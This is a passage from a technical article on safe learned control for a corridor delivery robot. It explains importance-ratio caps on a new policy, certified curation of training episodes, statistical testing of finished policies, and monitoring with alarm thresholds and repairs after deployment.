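Prinster and colleagues instead restrict the new policy. They start with recordings of a policy known to be safe and weight each recorded action by how much more often the new policy would choose it:

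> expected harm of new policy = average of (P_new(action) / P_old(action)) × harm

Suppose the old policy drives fast past a doorway on 10% of visits and the new one would do so on 30%. Each recorded fast pass then counts three times, which is the ratio of the new rate to the old. The method caps this ratio and uses the safe recordings to find how high the cap can go within the user's risk limit. During use, the system discards some of the new policy's proposed actions to keep the ratio under the cap.

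The researchers tested the method on tasks such as answering medical questions and designing molecules. Driving is harder because each action affects the states that follow. Applying the simple formula to a whole delivery would mean multiplying the ratios over all 500 steps, and a ratio of 1.01 at every step gives a product of about 145.

### Certifying the training data

Haroon and Fleming, whose policies imitate the safest recorded episodes, check the recordings before any policy exists. Their procedure, certified safety curation, ends in either a certificate or a refusal:

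1. Collect 1,000 comparisons of short clips and train a network to score how safe each state is.
2. Average the scores over each episode and rank the episodes.
3. Draw 200 episodes at random and label each "yes" or "no" for whether it exceeded its budget.
4. Take the top 15% of the ranking and count the unsafe labels in it. Calculate the chance of seeing so few if just over a quarter of the selection were unsafe. Accept the selection if this chance is at most 10%.
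5. Extend the selection to the top 20%, 25% and so on, up to 70%. Stop at the first one that fails, and certify the last one that passed.
6. If even the top 15% fails, refuse a certificate and return a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

About 30 of the 200 labelled episodes fall in the top 15%. If a quarter of a large selection were unsafe, the chance of four or fewer unsafe labels among 30 would be 9.8%, and the chance of five or fewer would be 20%. A selection therefore passes with at most four unsafe labels. This test is demanding with so few labels, because a selection that is really 20% unsafe meets the requirement but passes only about a quarter of the time. Many refusals are therefore a sign of too few labels, although more labels will not help if every possible selection is too unsafe.

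The researchers repeated the random draw 2,000 times for each trained scoring network on 14 tasks. The share of draws that produced a false certificate never exceeded 7.8%, below the permitted 10%. That limit counts all draws, including those that produce no certificate, so most of the certificates issued can still be wrong. On the Ant running task, only 25 of 6,000 draws led to a certificate, and all 25 were wrong. A certificate is therefore trustworthy only if the procedure had a good chance of issuing one, and the same 200 labels can be used to roughly estimate that chance.

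The next table compares ways of choosing which episodes to imitate, by the number of tasks on which the resulting policy kept its average cost within the budget.

| Episodes to imitate | Tasks within budget, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| All of them | 2 |
| A random selection | 1 |
| Chosen from comparisons, with 200 yes-or-no labels | 12 |
| Chosen with a yes-or-no label on every episode | 12 |
| Chosen by a classifier trained on 200 yes-or-no labels alone | 11 |
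| Chosen by a model trained on the numeric costs of the same 200 episodes | 12 |

Haroon and Fleming's method matched full labelling with far fewer budget labels, and both failed on the same three tasks. Eight of the method's 12 successes came from selections without a certificate, so a missing certificate doesn't mean that the policy will be unsafe.

The comparisons added little, since a classifier trained on the 200 labels alone came within one task of the original procedure. But training that classifier uses all the labels, leaving none for a certificate. When the researchers trained on half the labels and checked on the other half, the procedure issued certificates about as often as the original did. Numeric costs brought no clear gain either. Their one-task advantage is within the variation between random draws, and the selections made with them contained more unsafe episodes on 11 of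 the 15 tasks.

With up to 30% of the comparisons flipped, the rate of false certificates stayed within the permitted 10%, though it reached that limit once. Flipped comparisons make the ranking worse, but the 200 budget labels then reveal the problem.

This protection depends on correct budget labels. If labellers missed 40% of the unsafe episodes, a selection that was 25% unsafe would appear to be 15% unsafe. It would then pass the first check about half the time instead of a tenth of the time. If a project can double-check only some of its labels, it should choose the ones the certificate is based on.

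### Testing the finished policy

Safe training data can still produce an unsafe policy. On the Swimmer task, where a simulated robot must swim below a speed limit, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe. This was well within the 25% limit, although the procedure had not certified the selection. The policy trained on these episodes had an average cost of 59, against a budget of 20. Even a policy that imitated only episodes within the budget had a cost of 37. A larger selection from the same ranking gave a cost of 15, which suggests that the cautious selection had left too little data to imitate well.

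The finished policy therefore needs its own test. Once training ends, each new episode is an independent trial, so the designer can count the episodes that exceed the budget and calculate an upper limit on the probability of exceeding it. Haroon and Fleming ran 100 episodes for each of five training runs per task. Pooled over the 15 tasks, the upper limit at 90% confidence was 22% for the curated policies and 63% for policies that imitated everything. Many policies that met the budget on average still exceeded it in a substantial share of episodes.

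Every retrained policy needs this test, even if the data and settings are the same. On one of the circle-driving tasks, five training runs that differed in their random choices had average costs between 4.7 and 59, against a budget of 25. It was hard to predict which runs would fail from the statistics of the selected recordings.

All the comparisons and labels in these experiments were synthetic, generated from the benchmark's own cost function, so the experiments test the statistics but do not show how well people would make the judgements. The corridor robot's owner would also need to test the labellers, for instance by including some runs with measured outcomes among those they judge.

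### What to watch after deployment

The operator needs a record of harm that doesn't depend on the constraint, such as bumper contacts, complaints and times staff had to stop the robot.

It helps to choose an alarm level in advance. Suppose testing indicates that at most 1% of deliveries involve a near miss. The chance of four or more near misses in the first 100 deliveries would then be less than 2%, so four is a reasonable point to stop and investigate. Operators should also stop the robot after a single serious injury, regardless of the number of near misses.

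New kinds of danger raise the miss rate more than a changed mix of known ones. Feldman and colleagues varied how often their simulated quadcopter started on each side of the room. The miss rate stayed close to the intended 5% if the stored error states included both sides, but if they included only one, it rose sharply as flights from the other side became more common. If the permitted miss rate is 10% and a tenth of all errors are of a new kind that the warning region never covers, the overall miss rate rises to 0.9 × 10% + 10% = 19%.

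The operator can detect such a change by comparing each new error state with the stored ones before adding it. The comparison gives a *p-value*, roughly the share of stored error states whose scores are at least as high as the new one's. If nothing has changed, these values should be spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. Three in a row below 0.1 would then occur about one time in a thousand, so they strongly suggest a new kind of error.

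The right repair depends on what the operator finds.

| Finding | Repair to a written cost | Repair to a learned cost |
|---|---|---|
| The robot now needs 1.3 m to stop from 2 m/s, because its tyres have worn | Raise k from 0.255 to 0.325 | Relabel states between the old and new boundaries |
| The robot hits trolleys, which nobody had listed as a hazard | Add a cost for trolleys | Label examples with trolleys, and check that the inputs show them |
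| The same readings are safe on some days and dangerous on others | Add a sensor or assume the worst case | The same, since more labels won't settle the conflict |
| The robot avoids a harmless corridor | Find the term responsible and correct it | Label states in that corridor, which new recordings won't contain |

If someone can describe what the misjudged cases have in common, rewriting the cost function is usually quicker. A hand-written minimum can also correct a learned cost that permits too much. If the cases look dangerous but nobody can say why, the operator should label more states like them.

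After either repair, the designer has to retrain the policy and repeat the tests on fresh examples. The count of deliveries without an incident also restarts from zero. In the meantime, the robot can keep working at 1 m/s, because at that speed it can stop within about 0.33 m on a wet floor, even with the worn tyres.
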